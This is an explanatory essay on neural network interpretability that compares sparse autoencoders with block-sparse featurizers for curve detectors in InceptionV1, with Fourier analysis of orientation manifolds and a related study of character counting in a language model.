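A feature manifold is a continuous shape, such as a curve or a surface, along which a network represents a varying property. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives an example with points on a circle. Two coordinates are enough to describe the circle, but sparse autoencoders lowered their loss slightly by using dozens of features, each active on a short arc.

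The gain comes from a lower penalty. Suppose n feature directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The autoencoder can reconstruct any point on the circle between two neighboring directions exactly by combining the two features. The penalty is highest halfway between them, at λ / cos(180°/n), which is 1.41λ with four features, 1.08λ with eight and 1.01λ with 24. Each increase in n lowers this maximum, but by less and less.

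When the points also varied in distance from the centre, Michaud and colleagues found that extra features soon stopped helping, probably because a narrow feature depends on a threshold. A feature with a threshold of 0.9 fires on points at radius 1 within 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. Curves in photographs also range from faint to high-contrast, so the autoencoder may not keep dividing them forever. Michaud and colleagues leave open how far this happens in real networks, because nobody knows the shapes of their feature manifolds well enough.

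### One block for every orientation

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a block-sparse featurizer, which assigns each feature a subspace instead of a single direction. The subspace consists of all combinations of a few directions, which together are called a block. Net2Vec also combined channels, but it used one weight per channel for each concept, so each concept had a single direction.

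In the version they applied to InceptionV1, block g has b perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix D_g. The method computes

z_g = γ x D_gᵀ

where γ is one learned scaling factor for all the blocks. It keeps the blocks whose lists z_g have the greatest length, sets the others to zero and reconstructs the activation as

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

Training minimises the reconstruction error. Sparsity limits only the number of active blocks, so an active block can use all its directions at once. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction within the block indicates which variant it is. For example, a block with two directions could represent a curve by (3, 4), which means a strength of 5 and an angle of 53 degrees. The coordinates can be negative because they don't pass through a ReLU. A ReLU would restrict the angles in a two-direction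 block to a quarter of a circle.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data, made by adding together points from a few lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. This shows that the method works when the data are sums of a few low-dimensional shapes, but real activations may not have that structure.

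For InceptionV1, each block had 16 dimensions. When the model was shown drawn curves in 1,800 orientations, one block was active at every orientation. This block replaced many separate curve features with a single feature whose coordinates changed as the curve turned.

### From circles to a tuning curve

Let m(θ) be the block's contribution to the reconstruction for a curve at orientation θ. A full turn brings the curve back to its starting orientation, so m(θ) traces a closed loop. Fourier analysis writes any such loop as a sum of simpler ones, called modes. If these are circles, the sum is

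m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_k r_k (u_k cos kθ + v_k sin kθ)

where m₀ is constant and u_k and v_k are perpendicular directions of length 1. Mode k follows a circle of radius r_k and goes around it k times during one full turn of the curve. For this block, the first three modes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The variance of a circular mode is the square of its radius, so the three radii are in the proportions 1, 0.55 and 0.45.

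The single-unit tuning curve reappears when we project this loop on one direction. If the three circles lie in perpendicular planes, the direction

w = Σ_k (u_k cos kθ₀ + v_k sin kθ₀)

gives, apart from a constant and the overall scale,

w · m(θ) = cos(θ − θ₀) + 0.55 cos 2(θ − θ₀) + 0.45 cos 3(θ − θ₀)

The table adds a bias of −1 and a ReLU.

| Angle from θ₀ | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Sum | Activation |
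|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −0.28 | 0.45 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.90 | 0 |

The resulting curve detector fires within about 33 degrees of its preferred orientation. The higher modes narrow this range, which would be 60 degrees with the first mode alone, scaled to the same peak. Changing θ₀ produces a detector for any other orientation from the same loop, including one that falls in a gap between the ten units.

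The second mode repeats every 180 degrees because

cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos(2θ + 360°) = cos 2θ

Rotating the curve by half a turn takes the second mode all the way around its circle but reverses the first mode. A direction that lies only in the plane of the second mode therefore responds equally to an arch (∩) and a bowl (∪). A direction with more weight on the second mode than on the first can produce an echo, a weaker response half a turn from the preferred orientation. For example, if the projection is cos(θ − θ₀) + 1.1 cos 2(θ − θ₀), it equals 2.1 at the preferred orientation and 0.1 after half a turn. Fel and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the curve units whose responses Olah and colleagues found to repeat every 180 degrees.

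### Whether separate curve features are an artefact

Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are "an artifact of the featurizer" and not a property of the network. They argue that an ordinary sparse autoencoder is penalized for each active direction, so it minimizes the penalty by describing a continuous loop in pieces.

This is a good argument against treating the number of autoencoder features as a fact about InceptionV1, since that number can change with the size of the autoencoder and the strength of the sparsity penalty. But it does not apply to the ten original curve detectors, because they are channels of the trained network. Researchers found their separate preferred orientations without a sparse autoencoder.

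A block that covers every orientation is also limited evidence of a shared subspace. Ten channels span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block could contain all ten curve detectors even if the network used each one separately. The more informative result is that six dimensions, two for each of the first three modes, hold 89% of the block's variance.

Because Fourier modes can describe any loop, the researchers checked that neither noise nor their method had produced the higher modes. They took the network's response to the drawn curves, kept its first mode and replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength. When they passed this altered response through the same block, almost nothing appeared in the second and third modes.

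The check leaves out the most relevant alternative, a set of separate detectors with bell-shaped tuning curves. Suppose every detector has the same Gaussian tuning curve, with standard deviation σ in radians, centered on its own preferred orientation. The variance of their joint response in mode k is then proportional to e^(−k²σ²), wherever the preferred orientations lie. The last row of the table gives the result for an invented family of such detectors with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

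| Share of variance (%) | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First mode plus noise, through the block | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Invented separate detectors | 43 | 30 | 16 | 7 |

The invented detectors reproduce the network's own response quite closely, and their first three modes hold 90% of the variance. So although the Fourier modes are real, they are not enough to determine whether the network represents curves with separate detectors or a continuous loop. The calculation is not evidence for separate detectors either, because overlapping detectors trace a continuous loop in activation space as the curve turns.

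In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) treat separate features and a continuous curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, tracks the number of characters in a line of text. Ten sparse features, which they compare to curve detectors, covered the range of counts, and the features' combined activity followed a curve that lay mostly in six dimensions. They found that the continuous description made some steps of the computation simpler, but they needed the separate features to discover it. Their autoencoders of different sizes also divided the counts in much the same way, so the division was not arbitrary in that case.

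They also show mathematically why Fourier modes appear when each point on a circle resembles only its neighbours and a network has few dimensions to represent the points in. The resulting loop has ripples. By their account, Olah predicted these ripples and Gorton observed them in InceptionV1's curve features before Fel and colleagues measured the modes of a single block.

The evidence for the curve block comes from one network and from drawn curves, which can activate the units unusually strongly. In photographs, curves also differ in radius, contrast and texture, and other features are active at the same position, so the block's contribution might follow a less regular path or the balance between the modes might change. *Structuring Sparsity* also studies DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, and SDXL, an image generator, but does not test either for a curve subspace. AlexNet, VGG19 and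 ResNetV2-50 contain similar curve units, so they would be good candidates for this test.

A bigger gap is that nobody has shown that InceptionV1's later layers use the subspace. Fel and colleagues changed a block's activations only in SDXL, where moving through a block for pretzels, for example, changed the pretzels in the generated images. This is evidence that some blocks affect what a network does, but it comes from a different network and feature.

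Gurnee and colleagues ran the kind of test that is missing for curves. Removing the six-dimensional subspace for character counts greatly increased the model's errors only where the next symbol should have been a line break. When they replaced the part of an activation that represented one count with the average for another, the model broke the line in a different place. In a similar experiment, researchers could show InceptionV1 a photograph of a circle and replace the block's contribution m(θ) at one point on the rim with m(θ + 90°). If later layers use the block's coordinates to determine orientation, the circle detectors in 4a should respond as if that piece of the rim had turned. The researchers would also have to check that other features stayed the same, because in superposition they may share directions with the block.

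### Why single channels may still matter

The block-sparse featurizer does not account for how a block's directions line up with the network's channels. Rotating the directions within a block, and the coordinates with them, leaves the reconstruction and the loss unchanged. This invariance is reasonable for describing where the activations lie, but the network's computation depends on the individual channels because the ReLU acts on each one separately.

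Suppose two channels have pre-activations of 3 and −2. The ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, it becomes (3.54, 0.71). Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −2) again. Whether the ReLU removes the negative value therefore depends on the directions along which we apply it. A curve detector relies on this removal to output zero when a curve faces the wrong way.

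The next layer is less restricted because its filters start with a weighted sum of the activations, so they can respond to a direction that combines ten channels as easily as to a single channel. The network could therefore create its curve signals in separate channels and then use them together as a continuous representation of orientation.

Some evidence suggests that the separate channels are useful units of description. The hand-built network in *Curve Circuits* relied on regular weights between pairs of channels, and Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units reduced accuracy on individual classes more than removing random combinations did. Neither result rules out a shared curve subspace, and the second does not concern curves.

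One could directly test how much the classifier depends on the original channels by rotating the pre-activations of the ten curve detectors among themselves, applying the ReLU and rotating the result back. The ten channels would still span the same subspace, but the ReLU would act along different directions. The measure of dependence would be the change in class scores for photographs with prominent curves.
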